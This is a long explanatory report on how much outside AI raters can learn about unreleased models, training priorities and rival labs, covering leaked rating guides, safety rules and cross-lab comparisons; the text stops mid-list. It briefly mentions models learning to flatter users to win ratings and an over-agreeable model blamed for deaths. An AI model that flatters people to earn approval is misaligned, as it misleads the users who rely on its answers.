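# What outside raters see of unreleased AI models and rival labs' outputs

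## What a rating task is and what it shows the worker

AI labs, companies that develop large AI models, pay outside workers to judge, compare, write and correct the models' answers. These raters are also called annotators, contractors, tutors or experts. Most find the work through an annotation vendor, a company such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor that recruits them and sells what they produce to the labs. Labs need this work while they are still building a model, so raters can work with unreleased models, and they often read guides that set out how the lab wants its model to behave. Competitors would like to see both the models and the guides. Labs closely guard the details of their training, so the evidence on how much information gets out through raters comes from leaks, lawsuits, workers' accounts and a few experiments.

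### Why labs buy human judgement

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns to write from enormous quantities of text, but the text alone does not teach it which of two plausible answers a person would prefer. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025) describes how OpenAI dealt with this for ChatGPT. Contractors rated the quality of its responses, a second model learned to predict their ratings, and training then rewarded ChatGPT for responses that the second model predicted people would like. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

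Ratings of this sort are a crude signal. Models pick up tricks, such as telling users they have made an excellent point, and an answer can sound expert while being wrong. This is less of a problem in programming, because a computer can check whether code runs, but no such check exists for a legal brief. Labs therefore pay lawyers, doctors and consultants to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer. In one of the rubrics OpenAI published for a medical benchmark, a model asked about an unresponsive neighbour earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR. The rubric has 16 further criteria. Rubric writers told Dzieza and Field that a single rubric can take ten hours or more. Industry insiders and investors put the labs' spending on training data in 2025 at over $10 billion, most of it by about five companies.

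### From the lab to the rater

Labs usually order rating work after finding a weakness in a model. A lab whose model is poor at chemistry, for example, pays a vendor to find chemists, according to *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Vendors often recruit under another brand. Raters for the vendor Surge log in to a platform called Data Annotation Tech, and those for Labelbox work for Alignerr. A separate recruiter may also come between the vendor and the worker. One worker, whom Dzieza calls Katya, answered an advertisement from a firm named Crossing Hurdles and was then interviewed by Mercor's AI interviewer. Once hired, she joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already working, and other workers reviewed her finished tasks. Her managers referred to the lab that had ordered the work only as "the client".

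Some labs hire raters directly instead of through a vendor. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, Khaleda Khan describes six months on contract at xAI, where she corrected the chatbot Grok's transcriptions and traced how it arrived at false answers.

The tasks themselves fall into a few families:

- Writing model answers. The rater composes the ideal response to a prompt, which the trade calls a golden output. Some labs also want a reasoning trace, in which the rater sets down every step in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself.
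- Side-by-side comparison. The rater reads two or more answers to one prompt and picks the better. A file of such choices is preference data, which a lab can use to train a model or to evaluate one.
- Writing rubrics, and grading other people's rubrics or using them to score answers.
- Making the model fail. Labs sometimes want rubrics only for prompts that their model gets wrong, so raters hunt for "stumpers". Red-teaming is a relative of this work, in which testers try to provoke harmful or forbidden answers.

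Many projects mix these. Mercor has teams of professionals invent a company and write a hundred or more documents for it. Another team then tries to find tasks that a model fails in that simulated office, and writes rubrics and golden outputs for those tasks.

The number of people who do this work depends on who is counted. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates, but that is the size of its pool, not the number working at any one time. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or more than $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed 4,968 openings on 5 December 2026, at a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. Respondents to an earlier survey in the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reported a median of $15 an hour.

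Secrecy depends more on how many people do the same work than on the size of the whole pool, because people doing the same work share instructions. According to an internal document obtained by the news site 404 Media (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*), OpenAI projects had more than ten thousand contractors in some cases. One Mercor project for Meta had about 5,000 people in its Slack workspace.

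### One task screen, taken apart

A rating task could reveal two kinds of secrets to the rater. Strategic information covers what a lab is working on, where its model is weak, whom it wants to beat and when it may release, and a rival can use it to change its own priorities. Algorithmic information covers the lab's training methods, the design of its data and the criteria by which it rewards a model, which would let a rival copy a technique.

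In an invented example, a rater opens a task in which a bakery owner attaches two lease offers and asks which costs less over five years. Below this prompt are two answers, A and B. The rater has to place the pair on a seven-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", score each answer from one to five for accuracy, for following the request and for tone, and justify the choice in a text box. A link opens a 14-page guide with a new notice at the top that, from today, raters must mark down any answer that flatters the user. The title bar reads "Heron 4, finance documents". A counter shows 1,140 tasks left, and a manager has written in the chat that the batch closes on Friday.

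The prompt reveals a subject, a language and a format. A single prompt about leases means very little, but a few hundred about leases, loans and spreadsheets suggest that the client wants its model to handle financial documents, which is strategic information. How much a worker can infer depends on where the prompts come from. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed that hundreds of contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily read real conversations between users and ChatGPT, and ordinary conversations mostly reflect what people happen to ask. Katya's second project consisted of chats that often seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. She could have concluded that the client was targeting language learners or South-East Asia, or that the pattern was an accident of sampling.

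The rater sees a model's work only in the two answers. Suppose answer A draws on both attachments and gets the sum right, while answer B invents a clause. The rater now knows what some model could do that week, but not which model. A might come from an unreleased model and B from last year's version or a competitor's model, or both might come from the same model on two attempts. Labs can hide the origin of an answer, a practice known as blinding.

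Workers can learn more about a model over time. A linguist who had written rubrics for a year told Dzieza that stumping the models became harder in late 2025. Whatever obscure theory or Indigenous language he tried, the model found the right papers, and his output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one if he was lucky. Others on the project saw the same. He had in effect measured a model's progress in his field without knowing which company made it. Khan, who knew she was working on Grok, could name breaking news and invented facts as major difficulties for it while she was there.

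The rating scale reveals a little algorithmic information. A lab that asks for comparisons is collecting preference data, and a lab that asks for a long checklist may be training against explicit criteria. The separate score for tone shows that someone at the client wants to track tone. But labs use the same forms to test finished models as to train new ones, and the rater cannot tell from the screen which purpose the ratings serve.

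The guide is the most informative part of the task, because in it the client states outright what the rater would otherwise have to infer. The flattery notice has a real counterpart in internal documents that Cox saw, which show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human-like. OpenAI's worry about sycophancy was already public, since lawsuits had blamed an over-agreeable earlier model for deaths. But a competitor could not learn from the lawsuits where OpenAI draws the line between warmth and flattery, or how it explains that line to thousands of people who must apply it the same way. Such a written standard is strategic information because it indicates the company's priorities, and algorithmic information to the extent that training rewards the model for meeting it.

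The codename in a project's name hides the client, but the "4" suggests three earlier rounds, and "finance documents" repeats what the prompts already revealed. Workers on Mercor's simulated companies also came across references to teams such as "Management Consulting World No. 133". If Mercor numbers these teams from one without gaps, and a worker comes across one at random, the usual statistical estimate of the total is twice that number minus one, or 265 teams. Even at four people per team, that would be about a thousand people on management consulting alone. The estimate is rough and the numbering may have gaps, but it fits Dzieza's own guess of hundreds or perhaps thousands.

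The remaining details are the counter and the Friday deadline. Work in this industry comes in bursts because the lab takes delivery of a batch, pauses the project while it sees how the data affects the model, and returns with a slightly different order. A rater who sees chemistry work stop and then resume for organic chemists only has watched a lab narrow down its problem. But a rushed deadline doesn't necessarily mean a release is coming, and projects also pause because labs shop around for cheaper vendors or purchases fall through. In November 2025 Mercor closed its Meta project, citing "scope changes", and invited the workers to a new one called Nova, which was the same job at $16 an hour instead of $21. That stop and restart did not reflect a change in Meta's research.

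The Heron screen shows raters a fair amount of strategic information but little about algorithms. Most of the strategic information is uncertain until it accumulates. Raters who write reasoning traces or rubrics see more of the lab's methods, since they produce the training material itself. Even they do not see how the lab turns a score into a change in the model, how it mixes their batch with others, or whether it discarded the batch.

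### The rater, the vendor and the thief

News reports about leaks from data work often conflate three quite different views. An individual rater sees part of one project for as long as the project lasts. Raters can learn more by talking to each other. In Slack channels for OpenAI work, they post examples and ask one another whether a colleague's answer looks AI-written. On Nova, Mercor removed all but two of the channels and switched off direct messages, which, whatever its motive, also made it harder for workers to pool what they knew. Raters also see more by changing projects. Between projects they sign up with several vendors at once, so one person may rate answers for competing labs within the same year.

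A vendor sees every order its clients place, including the volumes, the prices and each change in the specification. Efrati reports in *The Startup Fueling OpenAI and Anthropic's Coding Race* that several Google AI leaders asked the head of Turing, a company that supplies programmers, whether those programmers could teach Google's AI to code better. Turing's chief executive thus learned of a priority at Google before any rater had opened a task. All labs use several vendors and the large vendors serve several labs, so a few firms accumulate this knowledge.

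Some of it is algorithmic. People in the data industry told Dzieza and Field that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics, with millions of criteria, for one training run. A single rater could not have worked that out. Mercor, which raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation in November 2026, presents serving both labs and ordinary businesses as a selling point. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*: "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." Foody does not say that Mercor passes one lab's secrets to another, and a vendor caught doing so would lose its clients. Vendors do not know everything either. A senior employee of a large data company complained to Dzieza that the labs "want to keep us in the dark", and sometimes the labs have not yet decided what they need.

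Someone who steals a vendor's files could see much of what the vendor sees, without the vendor's reasons to keep it secret. Depending on what the files contain, the thief may also get the rubrics and golden outputs themselves, which another lab could train on. But the files would stop at the time of the theft and would lack the meetings and phone calls that explain them. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta as a client because of a breach. Such an incident is evidence of how vendors store files, not of what raters can see or repeat.

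### Why most of the evidence comes from leaks

Raters sign agreements that restrict what they can say about their work. Under one Mercor contract, they can describe it only in phrases like "providing expertise in XYZ domain to improve models for a top AI lab". Workers who discover the client's name are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. Some are so afraid of being fired that they disguise project codenames when talking online, calling a project named Raven "Poe". The contractors who spoke to Cox did so anonymously because they were not permitted to talk to the press, and most of the workers in Dzieza's article asked for pseudonyms. A few people, including Khan, have spoken under their own names, mostly in general terms.

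The remaining sources are leaked guides and messages, anonymous interviews, and contracts and complaints made public in court cases. Researchers can also run controlled experiments, and how labs act after a breach or a takeover gives some idea of what they fear losing. The leaked material is often the most precise, but journalists and workers chose it for their own purposes. Cox was investigating the privacy of ChatGPT's users, and Dzieza and the union researchers were concerned with pay and working conditions. None of them was looking for information a rival engineer would have paid for, and a rater who had sold such information would be unlikely to tell a reporter. The published leaks reveal few training methods, but for these reasons that is less reassuring than it seems.

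## What project instructions reveal about training priorities and safety rules

Journalists have obtained rating instructions for OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta projects, and a long safety guide that Surge AI wrote for its raters. Most of these documents describe what a good answer looks like, and few explain how a lab will train on the ratings. Their value to a competitor depends on how much it could have learned anyway by using the chatbot, reading the lab's published rules or looking through job advertisements.

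### OpenAI's guides for Project Lily

Raters on Project Lily read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user is asking for, and then rate and critique a set of answers from ChatGPT. According to Cox, who saw the instruction guides and the rating system, an excellent response should understand what the user wants, give accurate help, and have a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". A rival would learn little from this standard because other labs want the same things.

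The second stage is more informative. Raters write down the user's intent before they score anything, which gives OpenAI a record of how each of them understood the request. OpenAI may use these summaries only to catch raters who misread the prompt, or it may also train a model on them to help it work out what people mean. A rival couldn't tell which from the guide, but it could add the same step to its own projects within days. The summary stage is therefore a modest piece of algorithmic information.

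The guides get more specific on style. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which draws on Cox's reporting, lists faults that reviewers look for, including "AI-speak", condescension, emojis and sycophancy. It also gives examples of how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to talk about itself. ChatGPT may tell a user "I found some information", but it may not begin a sentence with "as a chef, I like to" or claim "I know what that's like", which both imply human experience. Many people would find the last phrase kind, so OpenAI was evidently willing to give up some warmth to stop ChatGPT from sounding like a person. A competitor that sells its chatbot as a companion might want to know about that choice before a model trained this way is released and anyone can discover it by using ChatGPT.

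OpenAI apparently thinks tone and helpfulness deserve a large workforce of their own. The reported pay is more than $50 an hour, so 300 raters each working 20 hours a week would cost over $300,000 a week in pay alone. The raters flag obvious factual mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy, which Tech Times UK takes as a sign that separate teams do that. ChatGPT's answers don't show how OpenAI organises its raters, so a rival could find this out only from someone inside the project or its vendor.

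### Google, xAI and Meta in Scale AI's files

Business Insider reviewed 85 documents, totalling thousands of pages, that Scale AI had left open to anyone with the link. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) summarises their contents. At least seven were confidential manuals for work on Bard, as Google's chatbot was then called. They listed Bard's weaknesses, including its handling of complex questions, and gave raters instructions for addressing them.

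Here Google admits in writing that Bard struggles with complex questions. Competitors could discover that by testing Bard themselves, but they couldn't see which of its many flaws Google had decided to pay to fix. The guidance on fixing those flaws would have been even more useful to them. Another lab could, for instance, take a manual's advice that a good answer to a complex question first splits it into parts, and give that advice to its own raters. Scale had also removed Google's branding from only some of the files. A manual about a chatbot's weaknesses would have been much less useful to a competitor who didn't know which chatbot it described.

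The files described at least ten generative AI projects for xAI. One of them, Project Xylophone, had 700 prompts meant to improve the quality of Grok's conversation on a wide range of topics. The prompts themselves would not have helped a rival much, since a competent team could write 700 conversation openers in a week or two. The project also reveals little about xAI's priorities, since every company with a chatbot cares about conversation. The list of projects is more useful because it indicates what else xAI was buying from Scale and, by omission, what it was not. It is still an incomplete record of xAI's training work, since xAI could have placed orders elsewhere and also employs its own tutors.

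Meta's files contained labelled audio clips for training a chatbot to speak, and documents that set standards for expressiveness. Two people who read the same written standard may disagree about whether a voice sounds lively or hysterical, and they can settle the disagreement by comparing the voice with the labelled clips. A rival building a voice assistant could have used the clips to train its own raters, or disagreed with the labels and set a different standard, but it would not have learned how Meta's model turns text into speech.

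Another Meta project, called Chordus and run by Mercor, taught models to check their answers against several web sources. A competitor that heard of Chordus would conclude that Meta wanted its models to search widely and compare what they found, but Mercor has publicly advertised similar work. A listing on the recruitment site hackajob sought people for "a leading AI-driven lab" to write research-style prompts that require browsing, review the models' responses and cross-check information across multiple sources. Nothing in the listing connects it to Chordus or Meta. Still, anyone who read it could tell that at least one lab was working on the problem, which would give a lab that had neglected it the same reason to start as hearing about Chordus would.

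### What Surge AI told its raters to allow

Safety rules interest people who want to misuse a chatbot as much as they interest competitors. The fullest leaked set is Surge's 83-page "Updated Safety Guidance", last updated in July 2024, which Blum (2025) described in *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public*. Surge tells raters at the start that most of the changes allow chatbots to do more than before, and that anyone who keeps marking harmless answers as unsafe is probably misreading the rules or overthinking them.

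Many of the rules come in pairs, with a request to refuse and a similar one to answer:

| Subject | The chatbot should refuse | The chatbot may answer |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | "How do I break into an office building?" | How people break into office buildings, in general terms |
| Guns | Instructions for making a 3D gun | How manufacturers make guns, what kinds exist and how they compare |
| Gay people | An essay claiming that they all push an agenda | A joke about them that insults nobody |
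| Medicine | Any medical advice | A statement that it can't give advice, with a referral to a professional |

In the burglary example, only the wording of the question changes. Asking how "I" can commit burglary suggests an intention, while someone who asks how "people" do it might be a novelist or a landlord. A burglar who had read the guide would know which wording to choose, but would get only a general account of avoiding security and looking for unsecured entrances. Another lab would gain a set of worked borderline cases, which take time to write and agree on. It would also learn that whoever set these rules thought the old ones too strict. That would have surprised nobody in the industry, because it was a common complaint about chatbots by 2024.

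Surge left raters to judge whether a joke was insulting and whether an explanation was detailed enough to serve as instructions. Thomas le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher on digital labour who spoke to Blum, described a "very murky, gray zone" in what chatbots may say. Futurism adds that "illegal" is a vague standard when laws differ between countries. Because of these gaps, the document alone would not show a rival what was allowed in practice. The rival would also need the raters' decisions, which go to the client as data.

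A lab's rating categories are easy to misread as evidence of its strategy. Raters were to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety", but this label only classifies text. A chatbot that discusses an AI takeover isn't helping anyone build a weapon or hurt themselves, so a company could file such conversations under "unrelated" and still worry a great deal about a takeover. Blum took the label to mean that superintelligent AI is no cause for concern, and le Bonniec saw in it a faith in technological solutions, but the label doesn't support either conclusion.

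It is also unclear whose rules these were. Surge told Blum that the document was several years old and purely for internal research, which fits poorly with an update made a year earlier and with instructions addressed to data workers. Surge's clients include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but nothing in Blum's account ties the guide to any of them. Even a client's name on a document doesn't establish whose rules it contains. *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*, a Business Insider report excerpted by beSpacific, describes a Surge spreadsheet of sources that raters on Anthropic's models could and couldn't use. Bloomberg and the New England Journal of Medicine were acceptable, while The New York Times and Reddit were not. Anthropic said that Surge had made the list without its involvement. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but vendors do write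 many of their own instructions, so a rival that inferred from the spreadsheet that Anthropic was avoiding certain publishers might have mistaken Surge's policy for Anthropic's.

### Leaked rules beside published ones

Labs publish some of their rules themselves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version already included a rule against sycophancy, so the Lily guides repeated a known aim on that point. OpenAI says the public text may leave out details but is fully consistent with the behaviour it intends. What has emerged from Lily supports this, since the ban on "I know what that's like" is a detail one would expect OpenAI to leave out, and it doesn't contradict the published rule.

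A leaked guide can fill in those details by giving phrases and borderline examples where the public text gives a principle. It also shows which principles the lab is currently spending money on. The rule about flattery, for example, is one among dozens in a published document of that length, but it is one of a handful of things that hundreds of people check all day under the Lily guides.

OpenAI widened this gap in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it announced that it had reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, and had retired much of the detailed guidance on style. It argued that more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. Raters who have to agree on whether an answer is too warm will probably still need examples, and if OpenAI no longer publishes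 them, an outsider would learn more from a leaked guide than before. But if OpenAI trains its models on the reasons behind the principles, it may in time give raters fewer fixed rules, which would leave less detail to leak. The Lily guides became public about six weeks before the reorganisation, so they can't show which will happen.

Leaked rules from other companies contain material the companies would not have chosen to publish. Reuters obtained a Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", that defines acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors who build and train Meta's products. The standards had allowed chatbots to hold "sensual" chats with children and to give false medical information. A competitor could have used this material more easily for publicity than for training a model. Willison (2025) writes in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold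 'sensual' chats with kids* that the reasons for keeping the document confidential were easy to understand, but that documents like it are among the best guides to how these systems can be expected to behave.

*New Documents Expose Meta's Complex AI Filters for Sensitive Content* (2025) describes less sensational, routine work in which Scale AI workers sorted prompts for Meta by sensitivity. They rejected anything that involved hate, child abuse or sexually explicit content, and flagged emotionally heavy subjects for more careful review. Any large company would prohibit the first group, so the second is more useful to a rival. It shows that Meta wanted its models to handle some uncomfortable conversations rather than refuse them all. By 2026 Meta's interest had turned to teenagers. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) reports that hundreds of contractors posed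 as young users and asked other companies' chatbots about suicide, drugs and sex. The contractors could easily infer Meta's concerns from this work, but the controversy over its standards had already made those concerns public.

xAI's priorities were public as well, because Elon Musk has often said that he dislikes "woke" chatbots. BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, a republished Business Insider article, shows how xAI put this into practice. A training document told its tutors, who judged Grok's answers, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". One sample prompt asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Musk had already used the same question in public to criticise Google's Gemini, so a rival could guess which answer xAI wanted. The document also defines wokeness, and that definition would have told a rival more,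 because tutors had to apply it to questions that Musk had never discussed.

### How quickly the information ages

The Bard manuals were old when journalists found them. Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024, and Business Insider reported on the files in June 2025, so the weaknesses they described probably belonged to models that Google had replaced at least a year earlier. But a document's age when it is reported is little guide to how long others had been able to open it. A competitor that had opened the links while contractors were still using them would have got much more recent information.

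Surge's guide was a year old when Blum wrote about it, and its ban on medical advice already looked dated. By then OpenAI had published the medical benchmark that gives a model credit for telling a user how to help an unresponsive neighbour. Surge's rule would have required the chatbot to decline and suggest calling a professional. The two documents may concern different labs, but a rival that took the ban as the industry's current standard would have been misled.

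Some instructions expire within weeks. One Lily reviewer complained that the rules constantly shifted and often clashed, so a single copy of a guide might be out of date by the time it reached a competitor. Whole projects can also stop. On Musen, a Meta project at Mercor, workers analysed videos for platforms such as Instagram and Facebook and expected to continue until December. According to VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, Mercor then paused the work and cut their promised hours, which one contractor called "all very sudden". Someone who learned of Musen in its last month would have learned of a priority shortly before it lost its workforce.

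Information about a model's weaknesses goes out of date fastest, because the lab is paying people to fix them. Rules about tone and safety last somewhat longer, though a scandal or a new policy can overturn them in a day. Methods last longest, because a step like the one in which Lily raters summarise a user's intent will be as easy to copy in 2028 as it was in 2026, whatever model it is used for. This is also why the breach at Mercor worried labs more than a single leaked guide would. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach may have exposed criteria for selecting data, labelling protocols and training strategies, which is more than any of the instructions discussed here reveal.

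### What the documents leave out

Journalists saw only some of the project instructions that exist and published only part of what they saw. Cox had access to real prompts from Lily but quoted none of them, to protect a source. The 85 Scale AI files were the ones with open links, and a client's most sensitive project may have been better protected. Editors also prefer rules that readers can react to at once, such as whether a chatbot may joke about gay people, over technical details such as a table of weights for scoring database code.

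Instructions also show what a client wants from its raters, but raters may not follow them. Contractors on OpenAI projects told Cox that colleagues had used AI to do their rating, against the rules, and that some lost their jobs over it. Reviewers who try to catch this aren't allowed to use AI detectors, which one document describes as unreliable, so they have to look for repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work. They also aren't allowed to tell a worker how they detected the AI use, because that could make the next attempt harder to spot. A fourth contractor, who has trained models for several AI companies, sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, but wasn't sure it made much difference with hundreds of other people rating too.

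OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its released models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec. A rival with the Lily guides would therefore know that OpenAI wanted less flattery, but would still have to test ChatGPT to find out whether its flattery had decreased.

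## Ratings of a lab's answers against a rival's

Labs can test a model against its previous version, but they also pay raters to compare its answers with a competitor's, because customers choose between different companies' models. The competitor's answers are rarely secret, since anyone can get them from its public model. But a rater may learn which competitor the lab has picked, what the lab counts as a better answer, and where the lab's own model does worse.

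### Gemini against Claude

In December 2024, raters working on Google's Gemini noticed that some of the answers they were comparing with Gemini's came from Anthropic's Claude. TechCrunch obtained their correspondence, which Techzine's *Google uses Anthropic's Claude to improve Gemini AI* and The Decoder summarise. The raters had up to 30 minutes per prompt to decide which answer was better, based on criteria such as truthfulness and comprehensiveness.

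Google's blinding was poor. The rating platform contained references to Claude, and at least one answer included the sentence "I am Claude, created by Anthropic." That sentence alone would be weak evidence, because chatbots learn from text written by other chatbots and sometimes name the wrong company as their maker, but the platform's references to Claude supported it. A filter that deleted company names would have hidden the origin of that answer, though raters may also recognise a model by its style.

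The raters soon noticed that Claude and Gemini handled safety differently. One wrote in an internal chat that Claude's safety settings were the strictest. Claude refused one prompt that Gemini answered, and a rater called Gemini's answer a serious safety breach because it included nudity and bondage.

Anthropic would have learned little from this, since it could have put the same prompt to the public version of Gemini. But if the answer came from an unreleased version, Anthropic would have learned of a flaw before Google fixed it or released the model. Google's rule for scoring such pairs would have been even more useful. Claude's refusal contained nothing false but wasn't comprehensive, so the two reported criteria don't determine which answer should score higher. Google had to decide whether to rate a refusal above an explicit answer, and a rater who knew the decision could have told Anthropic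 whether Google meant to make Gemini stricter.

The raters had only recently begun to see references to Claude, which suggests that Google had just added it to the models it measured Gemini against. But Claude might have been among them for months before a fault in the platform exposed its name.

A single rater could notice a large gap between Claude and Gemini in half a working week. A rater who spent the full half hour on each comparison would finish 40 in 20 hours. If the rater preferred Claude in 28 of them, the result would be hard to attribute to luck, because two equally good models would produce one that favourable to Claude less than 1% of the time. Noticing a small gap, with Claude winning 55% of the time, would take about 400 comparisons, or 200 hours.

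These figures hold only if the rater knows which answer is whose and can judge both. Google's raters often couldn't judge the answers. Techzine had reported a week earlier that Google required them to rate answers outside their expertise, and that some of them worried about inaccurate information on subjects such as healthcare. A rater without medical training might prefer the longer answer. Google can correct for this by pooling many people's ratings and sorting them by subject, so it knows much more about Gemini's losses than any of its raters does.

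A comparison can also give information to the competitor. A lab that collects Claude's answers through Anthropic's API has to send Anthropic its test prompts. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which draws on WIRED's reporting, OpenAI did this before it released GPT-5 in August 2025, comparing Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm and defamation. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* treat a customer's prompts as confidential and don't let Anthropic train on them, but OpenAI was still relying on a competitor to keep private the prompts that showed its priorities.

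### xAI's attempt to overtake Claude

The choice of rival was even less secret in a project that xAI ran through Scale AI in 2025. In July, Business Insider reported that Scale's raters were working to move Grok past Claude 3.7 Sonnet on WebDev Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors ask for a web application, see what two models produce and vote for the better one.

LMArena's *WebDev Arena*, by the organisation that runs the leaderboard, explains how it turns these votes into scores. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model a single number and estimates the chance that one beats another from the difference between their numbers. On the usual scale for such scores, the chance that model A beats model B is

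1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400)).

In a 2025 table from LMArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with about 1,363 points and an early version of Grok 3 came fourth with about 1,147. Under the rating formula, those scores give Claude a 78% chance of beating Grok. Anyone, including xAI, could see from the table how far Grok trailed and which models were ahead of it.

The raters' prompts would not have revealed much either. AI CERTs' *Grok 3 Overtakes Coding Leaderboards Amid Benchmark Scrutiny*, a secondary account of Business Insider's reporting, describes prompts on Outlier, Scale's platform for raters, that resembled the tasks on WebDev Arena. LMArena had itself published visitors' most common requests, including a clone of the code editors VS Code or Cursor (4,189 times), a clone of WhatsApp (3,385) and a game of chess (3,154). Anyone could have used that list to write practice tasks.

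The raters knew, and the public didn't, that xAI was paying to improve its position on this leaderboard. A competitor who knew this would have been less impressed if the next Grok had jumped to first place, and would have tested it on other programming work before changing its own plans. A customer would have had the same reason for caution. But the information was useful only briefly, because Anthropic had already released Claude Sonnet 4, the successor to the model xAI was trying to overtake, when Business Insider's report appeared.

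Critics called the project "hillclimbing", meaning repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its score on a particular test. The risk is that the model improves on that test and nothing else. LMArena's chief executive replied, according to AI CERTs, that collecting data through contractors is a normal part of developing a model. The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that labs may neglect real progress when a leaderboard's prestige shapes their plans. Both can be right, because practice at building chess games may also teach a model to write better web code in general.

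Giving a model requests it is unlikely to have practised can show whether it has improved only on practised tasks. LMArena ran a related check by removing repeated requests from its data, which cut the votes from 103,096 to 61,473. The ranking barely changed, so no leading model owed its place mainly to popular requests at that point. The same check after xAI's project would have been a fair test of whether Grok had improved only on the tasks its raters had rehearsed.

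### Rewriting Bard to beat GPT-4

In a Scale project called Bulba, the comparison with a rival was more closely tied to training the lab's own model. Business Insider reported that in 2023 raters rewrote answers from Google's Bard, which were then compared with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4. One spreadsheet contained 1,729 rewrites. Raters could reportedly earn a 15% bonus for a rewrite that beat GPT-4, but they could not paste in text from ChatGPT.

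The project's most likely purpose was to produce better answers than Bard could, which a lab needs to train a model by example. If so, GPT-4 served as the standard that an answer had to exceed before Google paid extra for it. Comparing a rewrite with GPT-4's answer measures how good the rater is. To find out how Bard compared with GPT-4, Google could have shown raters Bard's original answers next to GPT-4's.

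If raters obeyed it, the ban on pasting kept GPT-4's exact words out of the rewrites, but it did not keep out GPT-4's influence. Suppose the prompt asks why bread goes stale, and GPT-4 explains that the starch recrystallises and that a refrigerator speeds this up. A rater who has read that answer can put both points in new words, add a tip about freezing and have a good chance of the bonus. Two of the three ideas in the rewrite then come from GPT-4, even though the rater wrote every sentence. Raters also did not need Google to supply GPT-4's answer, since anyone could open ChatGPT in another window.

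If raters broke the rule, as some on OpenAI's own projects did, Google could have trained Bard on OpenAI's text without knowing it. A bonus for matching a particular chatbot gives raters more reason to break the rule. The ban is therefore better evidence of what Scale and Google wanted to avoid than of what was in the spreadsheet.

A competitor that obtained the spreadsheet could have compared Bard's answers with the rewrites to see what Bard was getting wrong. It could also have identified the subjects in which GPT-4 beat even the paid human writers' rewrites, which would have interested any lab trying to catch up with OpenAI. And it could have trained on the rewrites, although 1,729 answers would probably have changed a model's style more than its knowledge. Google's choice of GPT-4 as the opponent would not have been surprising in 2023, when ChatGPT dominated the market that Bard had just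 entered.

### Evaluation or training

Google answered the reports about Claude by separating evaluation from training. Shira McNamara, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, told TechCrunch that the company compares model outputs in some cases as part of its evaluations, in line with industry practice, and that any suggestion that it had used Anthropic's models to train Gemini was inaccurate. The Decoder paraphrases this as a denial that Google uses Anthropic's models to improve Gemini "directly". A lab can make indirect use of a rival's answers in several ways:

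| What the lab does | Whether the rival's text enters training |
|---|---|
| Counts wins and losses to find subjects in which its model is weak | No |
| Pays raters to write answers that beat the rival's | Only if raters copy or paraphrase it |
| Trains a scoring model on which answer raters preferred | Yes, as an example to score |
| Trains its own model to reproduce the rival's answers | Yes, as the text to imitate |

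The scoring model in the table is the second model in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Labs usually fit its scores to raters' choices with the same Bradley-Terry formula that WebDev Arena applies to whole models. If raters keep preferring Claude's answers to Gemini's, the scoring model learns to give high scores to whatever Claude's answers have in common. It would then reward Gemini for writing that way, even though nobody had trained Gemini to repeat Claude's sentences.

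There is no evidence that Google did this, and McNamara's denial, read in the ordinary way, rules it out. But a rater could not have confirmed the denial, since the rating screen looks the same for both purposes. The raters' correspondence can show that Google compared the two models, but only Google's records could show what it did with the results.

It is more reasonable to distinguish training from evaluation by whether a rival's text, or ratings of that text, went into the training data than by whether the lab learned from the comparison. By that standard, Google's account of the Claude comparisons describes evaluation. Bulba's rewrites were probably training material, but if raters followed the rules, they wrote that text themselves. One objection to Google's distinction is that labs evaluate their models in order to improve them. If the comparisons show that Gemini loses on tax questions,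 Google will order more training data about tax, and Claude will have helped to improve Gemini even though none of its text was used. But labs routinely publish tables that compare a new model with its competitors, and nobody could make or check such a table if learning from a comparison counted as training.

The terms of service that OpenAI and Anthropic impose on their users draw the line less clearly:

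- OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals, forbid using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". They also forbid presenting output as human-written, so a rater who handed in ChatGPT's text as a rewrite would break two rules at once.
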